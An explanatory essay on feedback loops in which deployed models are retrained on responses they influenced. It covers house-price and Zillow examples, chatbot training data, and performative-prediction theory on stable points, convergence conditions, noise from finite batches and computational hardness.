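# Feedback loops between deployed learning systems and their users, modelled as random perturbations of the weights

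## How a deployed model comes to learn from responses it caused

A feedback loop forms between a learning system and its users when people react to the system's outputs and the developer trains the next version on those reactions. Recommendation engines, credit scores, price estimators and chatbots can all be part of such a loop. Research on these loops comes from statistical physics, work on recommender systems, and performative prediction, which is the study of forecasts that alter what they forecast. Each pass through the loop changes the model's weights. An engineer could predict the direction of some of this change, but the rest is random because any batch of users is a finite sample of people who vary. Whether the loop is safe to leave running depends largely on whether these changes die out, accumulate or grow.

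### Weights, training and deployment

A machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate an output from an input. Researchers usually write the whole set as θ (theta). In a simple house-price model, one weight might be the number of dollars added for each room, and another the number subtracted for each mile from the city centre. A language model has billions of weights, and few have such a clear meaning.

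Training sets the values of a model's weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are largely random. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to reflect the patterns in real text, and the guesses improve as it repeats this over millions of sentences.

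Deploying a trained model means making it available to users, and its weights normally stay fixed from then on. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for a released language model to keep changing in use, identifies lost certification as the main drawback of such changes, because test results, safety reviews and outside sign-offs all apply to one exact set of weights. Developers therefore usually collect responses for a while and then fit a new version of the model to them. One cycle of deploying, collecting and fitting is called a retraining round.

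### A house-price predictor over two rounds

Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, built a small simulation of such a loop. The program started with 30 per cent of a standard set of Boston housing records, fitted a model to three quarters of them and held back the remaining quarter to score it. Simulated users then arrived one at a time. With probability *p* a user took the model's estimate as the price, give or take some random scatter; otherwise the house sold at the price in the original records. Each new sale entered the data and the oldest record dropped out. After a set number of sales, 20 in the published plots, the program fitted the model again. (Khritankov later generalised the idea mathematically, in Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*.)

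On an imaginary street, identical houses would each sell for $300,000 if nobody saw an estimate. The first version of the model estimates $320,000. Seven in ten sellers follow the estimate and three in ten ignore it, so the average sale price is 0.7 × 320,000 + 0.3 × 300,000 = $314,000. A second version, fitted only to those sales, estimates $314,000. Sellers respond in the same proportions, so the average sale price falls to $309,800, which becomes the third version's estimate. The error has shrunk from $20,000 to $14,000 and then to $9,800.

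This model in effect has only one weight, its estimate for the street. The retraining map is the rule that gives the average next weights from the present ones. Here it multiplies the present estimate by 0.7 and adds $90,000. The loop strength, written ρ (rho), is the share of a small change in the weights that carries over, on average, to the next round. On this street ρ is 0.7, and because it is below 1, the error shrinks towards zero over successive rounds.

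The steady slide from $320,000 towards $300,000 is the drift. But actual batches of sales vary around the average. If 20 houses sell and 16 of the sellers follow the estimate instead of the expected 14, the second version estimates $316,000. This random movement, which comes from fitting to a finite number of varying responses, is the diffusion.

The estimate comes back because three in ten sellers ignored it. Their prices are independent data, meaning training data that the model's outputs did not affect. Without these sellers, ρ rises to 1, and an estimate of $320,000 produces sales at $320,000, which produce the same estimate again, for as long as the loop runs.

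### Selection and influence

On the imaginary street, the model influences what people do. A model can also shape its own training data through selection, by determining which events are recorded without changing anyone's behaviour. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the loops in them by the part of the process that the decision acts on. Its examples include both selection and influence. With selection, a hiring program learns about the skills only of the candidates whom the firm hired, and a lender sees repayments only from applicants who got a loan. With influence, a lender judges an applicant risky and grants the loan at a higher interest rate, which itself makes default more likely.

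Recording every case, whatever the model decided, removes selection but not influence. The lender could record every loan in full and still be recording defaults that its own interest rates helped to cause. Correcting for influence requires responses from people whom the model's output did not reach, or an estimate of what those responses would have been.

A system's predictions can become very inaccurate solely because they determine which data it collects. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which police officers go each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, and their reports from those districts become the data for the next prediction. Even if people commit the same number of crimes as before, officers find more crime where more of them are sent, so they keep being sent to the same districts,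 and the simulated pattern of crime becomes unrealistic compared with the historical records.

In many products, more than one of these routes operates at once. Pagan and colleagues cite voice assistants that work less well for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers give up on the product, which is influence. Their recordings then disappear from the training data, which is selection. The next version may serve the remaining non-native speakers even worse, and the developer may have trouble noticing because the users who would complain have left.

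### Chatbots, conversations and training

Neither route operates within a single conversation with a chatbot. The weights do not change during the conversation. A reply may depend on something the user typed earlier, but only because the software includes the earlier text in the input. "Memory" features do not change the weights either. The software developer Simon Willison calls ChatGPT's a relatively simple prompting trick, in which the system records a short note, such as the user's name, and inserts it into later conversations without showing the user.

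Users begin to affect the weights when the developer trains on what they wrote. ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to *What if I want to keep my history on*, and opting out covers only new conversations. If someone who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. For business customers, sharing is off by default.

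Both routes are therefore open. Personal accounts and people who like to rate things can supply a disproportionate share of the data, and every message a user sends after the first reply is partly a response to the model. Nobody outside the company can calculate from this information how strong the resulting loop is, because OpenAI's page gives no retraining schedule. Pedreschi and colleagues similarly complain that researchers do not know how often platforms retrain recommender systems on users' choices.

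### Fixed points, variance and random walks

A fixed point of a rule is a value that the rule leaves unchanged. If you type any positive number into a calculator and keep pressing the square-root key, the display approaches 1 and then stays there, because the square root of 1 is 1. In a feedback loop, a fixed point of the retraining map is called a stable point. It is a set of weights that stays the same on average when the model is retrained on the responses those weights cause. On the imaginary street, the stable point is $300,000. Despite the name, a loop can move away from a stable point after a small disturbance. Squaring, for example, also leaves 1 unchanged, but repeatedly squaring 1.01 gives numbers that grow without limit.

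Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely a quantity scatters. If the wait for one bus is either 9 or 11 minutes with equal chance, and the wait for another is either 0 or 20, both waits average 10 minutes. But the variance is 1 for the first bus and 100 for the second. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the wait itself. It is 1 minute for the first bus and 10 minutes for the second.

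A random walk is a running total of random steps. For example, a watch might gain or lose one second each day, with equal chance and regardless of what it did the day before. Its average error stays at zero, but nothing corrects the accumulated error, so the variance grows by 1 every day. After 100 days the variance is 100 and the watch is typically about 10 seconds off. After 10,000 days it is typically about 100 seconds off.

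Suppose the owner now corrects half of the watch's error each evening. The daily random step is as large as before, but it is added to only half of the previous day's error. The variance of the error then settles at 4/3, so the watch is typically a little over one second out, whether the owner has worn it for a month or for thirty years. This is a random walk with a pull towards a centre, which stops the randomness from accumulating but does not remove it.

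A feedback loop can behave like a watch that is never corrected or like one that is corrected regularly. If every seller on the street follows the model's estimate with a little random scatter, each batch of sales shifts the next estimate up or down. Later batches don't correct the shift, so the estimate wanders like the uncorrected watch. If three in ten sellers price independently, each round removes 30 per cent of any error and the wandering stays within bounds. Repeated training on a model's own output can also reduce the variety within the data, which is a separate problem called model collapse.

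### Two meanings of accuracy

After deployment, calling a model accurate can mean that its outputs match either induced responses, which are what users do after seeing the outputs, or uninfluenced responses, which are what the same users would have done without the model. A developer's records normally contain the induced responses. Developers mostly have to infer the uninfluenced ones, because nobody observes, for example, the price at which a house would have sold if its owner had never looked at the model's estimate.

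In the first round on the imaginary street, seven sales in ten match the estimate of $320,000 and the other three miss it by $20,000, so the average error on induced responses is $6,000. The error on uninfluenced responses is $20,000. Suppose that all the sellers then come to trust the estimate, and that a new railway station raises the uninfluenced price to $350,000. Sales still close at $320,000, so the error on induced responses falls to zero while the error on uninfluenced responses rises to $30,000.

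In Khritankov's simulation, the models' scores on the held-back quarter of the data rose round after round towards an R² of 1, which would mean that the model accounts for all the variation in prices. The rise was flattering because the held-back records came to include prices that users had taken from the model. Scores could stall or even fall, however, when fewer than half the users followed the estimates, and wide scatter in users' prices had a similar effect.

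Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, built the distinction into a theory of Zillow, the American property site that displays an automatic valuation, the Zestimate. Each home has a true value *v*, which they define as its value without interference from the algorithm, an estimate *z* and a sale price *p*. The error that matters is the variance of *v* − *z*, but the site can calculate only the variance of *p* − *z*. When sellers rely on the estimate, *p* moves towards *z* and the measured error shrinks. The site then reports more confidence, sellers who accept that confidence uncritically rely on the estimate more, and the measured error shrinks again. Meanwhile, true values follow a random walk, and fewer and fewer sale prices reflect it. In the theory, estimates eventually match sale prices perfectly and neither has any connection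 with true value.

Actual sellers seem to be far from that. Malik and Manzoor estimated reliance at 15 per cent, so a Zestimate $10,000 higher raises the expected sale price by $1,500. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, studied Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, using Zillow's unannounced changes to its algorithm in 2019 as a natural experiment. They found a much stronger effect on asking prices, which rose by 0.733 per cent when the Zestimate was 1 per cent higher. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1 per cent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by only 0.081 per cent. Because each effect is below one, errors in their simulation shrank at every stage and soon disappeared. The local price disturbances that followed the pandemic emergency of March 2020 also faded within months.

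The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Malik and Manzoor agree that a mistake about one home fades, but they worry that reliance increases as reported confidence grows. Neither a simulation with effects from 2019 nor a few months of pandemic sales can rule that out.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for cancer patients with good predicted survival. The model predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but also respond better to radiation, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. These patients die earlier than similar patients did before the policy, and the model then separates short survivors from long ones even more sharply. If the hospital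 retrained the model on these deaths, its predictions for such patients would drop further below the survival they would have had with treatment.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome, which makes a good model look inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a model that flags patients likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. Staff follow up with the flagged patients, and those who stay well as a result are recorded as false alarms. A new version of the model trained on those records would underestimate the risk that similar patients face without follow-up.

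For a chatbot, the uninfluenced response is harder to even define, because the user has nothing to rate without a reply. The nearest equivalent is the judgement the user would have reached independently on the same question. When a confident wrong answer persuades a user, their thumbs up accurately reflects the induced response but is a poor guide to anything else.

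## Writing the loop down as a rule for the weights plus random noise

On the imaginary street, the next estimate is 0.7 times the present one plus $90,000, plus random noise from which sellers happen to follow it. While the estimate is $320,000, each house sells for either $320,000 or $300,000, so individual prices have a standard deviation of about $9,200. The average of *n* independent sales has a standard deviation √*n* times smaller. With 20 sales, the next estimate is typically about $2,050 from its expected value of $314,000, and with 2,000 sales it is about $205 away.

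A model with many weights follows the same kind of rule:

next weights = *G*(present weights) + noise, where the noise shrinks as 1/√*n*

Here *G* is the retraining map, which would give the next round's weights exactly if each round had unlimited responses. A real round has only *n* responses, and the noise is the difference between the weights it produces and those given by *G*. Collecting a hundred times as many responses makes the noise ten times smaller but does not change *G*.

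Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, use this form to separate two sources of error. They compare the actual series of models with an ideal series that starts from the same weights and always trains on unlimited responses. After one round, the two differ only because the first batch was finite. After two rounds, the second batch has added its own error, and it also came from users who were responding to slightly wrong weights. The first error therefore returns through the loop, multiplied by roughly ρ. (With many weights, a matrix takes the place of ρ.)

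### Choosing the state

The first step in writing such a rule is to choose the state, which is the present information needed to predict the next round. The weights are a convenient choice because the developer has an exact record of them. Veprikov and colleagues instead use the probability distribution of the data and prove which distributions it can approach in the long run. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013), which includes a pilot study on part of a search engine, uses the predictions. In its simplest case, raising today's prediction by δ raises tomorrow's by βδ, so β plays the same role as ρ but doesn't require looking inside the model.

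A more detailed approach also gives each user a state. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bored viewer. The viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the recommended video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If every video has quality 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. One video of quality 0.5 then cuts attention span to 1.5, so the next video of quality 1 gets a watch time of only 1.5. A developer who records only watch time would underrate that second video. A rule based on the weights alone can miss such effects, but tracking every user's attention would require measurements that few developers have.

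### How responses depend on the weights

In performative prediction, the link from weights to responses is called the distribution map. It is written *D*(θ) and gives the distribution of data that would result from deploying weights θ. Developers seldom know this map, so many examples assume it is linear. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) simulates responses as a baseline, plus a multiple of the deployed weights, plus random noise. If the model has one weight and a single constant input, and training doesn't penalize large weights, the retraining map is a straight line with slope ρ.

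The slope can be negative, in which case Fybish and Susnjak call the loop self-negating. The hospital readmission model is one of their examples. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system whose users crowd onto the route it predicts will be fastest, making it slow. If ρ is −0.5, a predicted journey time that is 10 minutes too long leads to one that is 5 minutes too short in the next round, then one that is 2.5 minutes too long. If ρ were −1.2, the errors would still alternate in sign but would grow each round.

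A straight line may describe the loop over only a small range of weights. In a lending simulation by Gao and colleagues, higher predicted risk leads to higher interest rates, which drive away the safer borrowers. The share of applicants from a riskier group follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 80 per cent. With a gentle curve, the loop strength near the stable point was about 0.008. When they made the curve 80 times steeper and shifted it slightly, the strength rose to 0.57. A value of ρ measured at one set of weights may therefore be a poor guide to how the loop behaves at weights further away.

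### Whether users remember earlier versions

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that, in the standard setup, people react to each version as if it were the first ever deployed. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) similarly assumes that, given the latest prediction, earlier ones add no information about the feedback.

This is doubtful wherever people adapt slowly. A loan applicant may take months to build a credit history that suits a new scoring rule, as *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) points out. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) introduced models in which responses depend on the history of deployed versions, and assumed that the influence of old versions decays geometrically. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows responses to depend on the history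 in any way.

Suppose ρ is 0.5, but in each round users move only halfway from their old habits to their eventual response. An error in the weights then shrinks by about a quarter per round instead of a half. The stable point does not change. If the developer retrains less often, users have time to finish adapting and the simpler rule works again. Otherwise, the state has to include users' current habits as well as the weights.

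### How often the developer replaces the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses both refitting the model completely to the latest responses and taking a single gradient step, a small adjustment in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose a complete refit has a loop strength of 0.5 and the developer moves only a tenth of the way towards the refitted weights. The noise falls to a tenth of its size, but the loop strength rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, because the new weights are still mostly the old ones, errors included.

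Gradient steps are slower than complete refits but can be steadier. In the gentle version of the lending loop, Gao and colleagues assessed complete refits at round 6 and gradient steps at round 78. The 95 per cent interval for the weight was 0.025 wide with refits and 0.016 wide with gradient steps.

At the extreme, the model updates after every response. Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, prove that the long-run average of the weights is approximately normal here too, and that using *m* responses per update divides the variance of the noise by *m*. They acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, because each response is supposed to come from people who have already adapted to the latest weights. The developer would have to deploy every tiny update and then wait for people to adapt.

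### Where the loop enters the pipeline

Selection and influence are broad categories. The classification by Pagan and colleagues has five types of loop.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward for a decision | Members of a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college | Representation |
| Individual | What people are actually like | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions | Historical |
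| Feature | The measurements that the model uses as inputs | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol | Representation |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A patient whom a model expects to die receives only palliative care, and dies | Measurement |

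Representation bias means that the data leave out part of the population. Measurement bias means that the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters. Historical bias means that the data, though possibly accurate, describe people whom earlier unfair decisions have already changed. Several loops can run at once, and Pagan and colleagues note that lending can involve all five.

The rule depends on the type of loop. Individual, feature and outcome loops change what each record contains, which mostly alters *G*. Sampling and ML model loops change whose records the developer has, so they can alter the noise as well. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform had 1,000 users, 504 of them from a group with less interest in an item. Users left if the platform did not recommend the item to them, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger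 at the time. After 10,000 steps, only 89 users from the less interested group remained. An average over that group alone would be about 2.4 times as noisy as at the start, even if the total number of users never changed.

### When responses behave like random noise

No published model of a deployed system seems to add user feedback directly to the weights as noise. The nearest equivalent is *A neural network model for timing control with reinforcement* (2022), in which feedback on one attempt sets how much the connection weights vary afterwards, but it models people trying to produce time intervals of the right length. For deployed systems, researchers normally derive the noise from sampling error.

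The central limit theorem justifies treating this error as a random perturbation. If responses are independent, come from the same distribution and have a finite variance σ², the average of a large number of them is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. The individual responses don't have to be normal. A thumbs up or thumbs down rating has only two values, but the approval rate among 10,000 ratings usually follows a bell curve closely.

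Weights are usually more complicated than averages, but in a large sample each response moves the fitted weights a little, and the total movement is close to an average of these small contributions. Gao and colleagues prove the result for any fixed number of rounds as *n* grows, assuming that responses within a round are independent given the deployed weights. They also assume that the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), a condition that language models do not meet.

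Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, derive the noise for a model trained entirely on its own output. If each round uses *M* generated examples, the next weights are approximately normally distributed, with variance equal to 1/*M* times the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish one setting of the weights from nearby ones. Their proof covers a standard family of statistical models, and they caution that large neural networks have far more weights than the classical theory assumes. A rule plus random noise is therefore a reasonable working model for a chatbot's weights, but it has not been proved for that case.

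Small batches are a problem. If 1 per cent of users would give a reply a thumbs down, a batch of 50 ratings has a 60 per cent chance of containing none, and the fitted rate is then exactly zero. Fitting can also introduce an average error, which Jangjoo and colleagues find is proportional to 1/*M*. This error is therefore negligible next to the 1/√*M* noise in a large batch but may matter in a small one.

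Correlation between users is a bigger problem, because more data may not average out the noise it adds. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, assumes that users are independent but warns that they may learn from one another. Suppose each response has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of responses has a correlation of 0.05. The average of 100 responses then has a standard deviation of 0.244, compared with 0.1 if the responses were independent. For a million responses it is still 0.224.

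Messages from one person are not independent either. Li models a conversation in which each reply depends on the prompt and each new prompt depends on the last reply, while the weights stay fixed. The feedback strength within the conversation is the product of the reply's sensitivity to the prompt and the next prompt's sensitivity to the reply. At 0.5, the average over a long conversation has four times the variance it would have if the user did not adapt, so 100 messages estimate it about as precisely as 25 from a user who does not adapt. At 1, the variance grows with the length of the conversation, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Li calls the model highly stylised, and scores on a bounded scale could not diverge like this. The model is still a good reason not to use the number of messages as *n*.

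A bias that users share does not average out. If everyone's response is 0.1 too high, the average of a million responses is also 0.1 too high. The loop magnifies the bias, because each round adds another 0.1 to what remains of the error from the round before. At ρ = 0.9, the stable point moves by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

Deliberate manipulation can have the same effect. Pagan and colleagues include cases in which a group coordinates changes to its own data, knowing that the developer will train on them. If 5 users in 100 each add 4 to their response, the average rises by 0.2, or two standard deviations of the noise, which might be mistaken for chance. If 5 per cent of a million users do it, the average still rises by 0.2, which is now 200 standard deviations. A larger sample does not reduce the shift, but it makes the shift easier to notice if the developer knows what the average should have been.

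### A one-number model

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and each response to it is

*y* = *a* + ρθ + random scatter

Without the model, the average response would be μ = 1. Individual responses vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ = 1. Each round, the developer collects *n* = 100 independent responses and sets the new θ to their average. The next θ is therefore *a* + ρθ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1.

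At a stable point, θ = *a* + ρθ, so θ = *a*/(1 − ρ). Its position depends on *a*, and users could plausibly behave in at least two ways.

Users might partly conform, as the sellers on the street do. The average response then lies between the users' own view, μ, and the model's value, θ. It equals (1 − ρ)μ + ρθ, so *a* = (1 − ρ)μ. For any ρ below 1, the stable point is μ = 1.

Alternatively, the model's output might add to what users would have done anyway. Suppose θ is a video service's prediction of how many hours of cookery programmes its viewers watch each week. They would watch one hour unprompted. The service recommends more cookery when it predicts more interest, and these recommendations add half an hour of viewing for every predicted hour. Here *a* = μ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The stable point is 2, because viewers watch 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 hours when the prediction is 2. If each predicted hour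 added 0.9 hours of viewing, the stable point would be 10.

The random error follows the same rule in both cases. Multiplying an error by ρ multiplies its variance by ρ², and each new batch adds σ²/*n* = 0.01. With ρ = 0.5 and a known starting point, the variance is 0.01 after one round, 0.0125 after two and 0.0131 after three. It levels off at 0.0133, where the loop removes as much variance per round as sampling adds. In general, the variance settles at σ²/(*n*(1 − ρ²)) if ρ is between −1 and 1.

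| ρ | Stable point if users partly conform | Stable point if outputs add to users' own tendency | Long-run standard deviation of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.115 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 0.229 |
| 1 | Any value | None: θ rises by 1 a round on average | No limit: the variance grows by 0.01 a round |

The variance formula agrees well with simulations of the steep version of Gao and colleagues' lending loop, where the loop strength was 0.57. Ignoring inherited error there would make the estimated standard deviation about 18 per cent too low. The formula implies that intervals meant to contain the right value 95 per cent of the time would then contain it about 89 per cent of the time. In 10,000 simulated runs with 10,000 borrowers per round, they contained it 88.8 per cent of the time. Including the inherited error raised this to 94.7 per cent.

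At ρ = 1, conforming users repeat the model's output with some scatter, and θ follows a random walk, as in a model trained only on its own output. After 100 rounds its standard deviation is 1, as large as the scatter of individual responses, and it keeps growing. One independent response per round is enough to stop the growth. Added to the 100 echoes, it lowers ρ to 100/101, and the standard deviation settles at about 0.71. With a million echoes it would settle at almost the same value, because the noise would be smaller but ρ would be closer to 1. The general formula that Jangjoo and colleagues derived gives the same result.

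Noise and bias are separate effects in this model, so θ can be very steady and still be far from how users would behave uninfluenced. Suppose outputs add to users' own tendency and ρ is 0.9. Increasing the batch from 100 to 10,000 responses reduces the standard deviation of θ from 0.229 to 0.023, but θ still settles around 10, while uninfluenced users would average 1. If users conform to the outputs instead, the noise is exactly the same but θ is right on average.

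The developer may not be able to tell from the records which kind of loop is running. If the responses fit *y* = 1 + 0.9θ exactly, the users might have an uninfluenced average of 1, with the model's output adding the rest. Or they might have an uninfluenced average of 10 and mostly conform to the model's output, since (1 − 0.9) × 10 is also 1. Both groups would respond identically to any θ the developer could deploy. The model settles at 10 in both cases, which is right for the second group but ten times too high for the first.

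## Testing whether repeated retraining settles

In the one-number model, errors shrink to zero whenever ρ lies between −1 and 1. Real models have many weights, and developers rarely know the retraining map, so they need conditions under which errors shrink in every direction. *Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper that founded the field, gives such conditions. Its main theorem assumes unlimited responses in each round, so it describes the drift but not the random noise.

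### The convergence theorem

The theorem starts from the distribution map *D*(θ) and needs three numbers.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the responses can move for a given change in the weights. The theorem measures this movement with the earth mover's distance. If each set of responses were a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth would have to travel to turn one pile into the other. On the imaginary street, raising the estimate by $1,000 moves seven sale prices in ten by $1,000 and leaves the other three unchanged. The average movement is $700, so ε is 0.7.

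The other two numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a response moves by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss anywhere. When γ is high, the loss is a steep-sided bowl whose lowest point is hard to shift. For the street's squared error, β and γ are both 2.

The theorem gives εβ/γ as an upper limit on the loop strength ρ. (Most papers in the field use ρ for the limit itself.) If the limit is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it at a linear rate, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. In the street example, the limit is 0.7 × 2/2 = 0.7, which equals the true loop strength.

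The proof compares two settings of the weights, A and B, that are a distance *d* apart.

1. Deploying A and deploying B produce two sets of responses, which are at most ε*d* apart.
2. Refitting to B's responses gives new weights, *G*(B). The average loss on those responses has a slope of zero there, because *G*(B) is the bottom of the bowl.
3. Keep the weights at *G*(B) but swap in A's responses. The slope may no longer be zero, but it is at most β × ε*d*.
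4. The loss on A's responses has its own lowest point, *G*(A), and the slope rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from it. A slope of at most βε*d* therefore puts *G*(B) within βε*d*/γ of *G*(A).

One round of retraining thus turns a gap of *d* into a gap of at most (εβ/γ)*d*. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining moves any two settings closer together. Stable points don't move under retraining, so there can be at most one. Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about rules that shrink all distances, guarantees that one exists.

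Settling can still take a long time. Cutting an error to a thousandth of its size takes 10 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99. A developer who retrains monthly would need 57 years to complete 688 rounds.

A loop can also settle when the theorem's condition fails. *Performative Prediction* includes a simulation with 18,357 credit records, in which loan applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Of the four values of ε tested, from 0.01 to 1,000, only 0.01 met the condition. In a smaller version with two features, retraining converged at ε = 25 but oscillated at ε = 100. The limit εβ/γ combines the worst case for the users with the worst case for the loss, and the two may never occur together in a real loop.

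With finite batches, the weights no longer converge exactly to the stable point. The paper proves that they enter a small neighbourhood of it and very probably stay there if εβ/γ is below one half and the batches are big enough. But the required batch size grows exponentially with the number of features. For data like the credit records, halving the neighbourhood's radius multiplies the required batch size by 2,048.

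### What goes wrong without each assumption

If the loss has no curvature, repeated retraining may never settle, however weak the feedback. Suppose the loss is *y*θ, which is linear in θ, with θ restricted to between −1 and 1, and users respond with *y* = εθ. If θ starts at 0.5, *y* is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes *y* negative, so the next fit is +1, and θ alternates between −1 and +1 forever for any ε > 0.

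Developers can add curvature by penalising large weights (regularisation), as in the credit simulation. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that regularisation can also eliminate the meaningful stable points. A heavy enough penalty holds the weights near zero whatever users do.

Without smoothness, the loss can have a sharp corner, and a small change in the responses can move that corner far. In one counterexample from *Performative Prediction*, each retraining sets the weight at the corner, and with ε = 0.1 the weight alternates between 2 and −5.

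Errors grow when users react too strongly, even if the loss is well behaved. For example, with squared error and responses of *y* = 1 + 1.1θ, retraining has a stable point at θ = −10, but a model that starts at θ = 0 moves away from it and reaches about 1,164 after 50 rounds.

The sensitivity condition also fails if responses jump. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of physicians who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff. A tiny change in the weights can move a patient across the cutoff, which changes the treatment and so the likely outcome. In the standard toy version, the response is 1 when θ is at most 1/2 and 0 when θ is higher. Refitting to the latest responses then makes θ alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists.

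### Stable points and lowest-loss points

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the responses that it induces. But deploying another model would change the responses, and that model might have a lower loss on the new responses than the stable model has on its own. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is judged on the responses it induces.

*Performative Prediction* illustrates the difference with biased coins. Suppose each coin would land on its favoured side 60 per cent of the time without a forecast, and each percentage point of forecast above 50 adds 0.3 points to the true chance. Retraining settles at a forecast of 64.3 per cent, which then equals the true chance. But squared error is lowest at a forecast of 75 per cent, even though the true chance is then only 67.5 per cent. The exaggerated forecast makes the coins more predictable,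 which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

For strongly convex losses, the paper proves that the two kinds of point are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the response, so they nearly coincide when the loop is weak. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* notes that in a stronger loop, a stable model can have the highest loss of all. For example, suppose the coins are fair and the true chance moves by 0.8 points for each point the forecast moves. Retraining converges to a forecast of 50 per cent, which has a squared error of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower error. A forecast of 100 per cent, for instance, raises the true chance to 90 per cent and has an error of 0.1.

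Most people would prefer the 50 per cent forecast here, since the alternative is accurate only because it biases the coin. Low loss on induced responses is therefore a doubtful goal in itself. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they affect events, but are often undesirable.

### Why strong loops are hard to stabilise

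Retraining can fail to converge once εβ/γ reaches 1, but a better method might still find a stable point. At least one stable point exists if the distribution map has finite sensitivity, the loss is convex and continuous, and the weights stay within fixed limits.

In January 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is slightly above 1. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game, and computer scientists think it unlikely that an efficient method exists. The result holds even for squared error and responses that change linearly with the weights, if each weight must lie between 0 and 1. With an error tolerance of 0.001, the hard cases begin by the time εβ/γ reaches about 1.07. Efficient methods do exist for a narrow range of values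 just above 1, but that range shrinks as the developer demands more precision.

The paper also shows that if a method can learn about the loop only by proposing weights and seeing what retraining returns, the number of proposals it needs can grow exponentially with the number of weights. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about computing.

These are worst cases built to encode difficult problems, so a particular recommender with a loop strength of 1.2 may still be easy to stabilise. But they rule out an efficient general-purpose procedure of this kind. A developer with a strong loop therefore has to either accept a weaker form of stability or rely on special structure in the responses. Other work from 2026 pursues both approaches.

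### Mixtures of models and no-regret learning

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo look for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The developer keeps several models and picks one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the responses the mixture produced.

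They obtain such mixtures using a property called no-regret. A developer's regret is the total loss of the models deployed so far, minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same responses. A training method is no-regret if the regret per round falls towards zero whatever the responses are.

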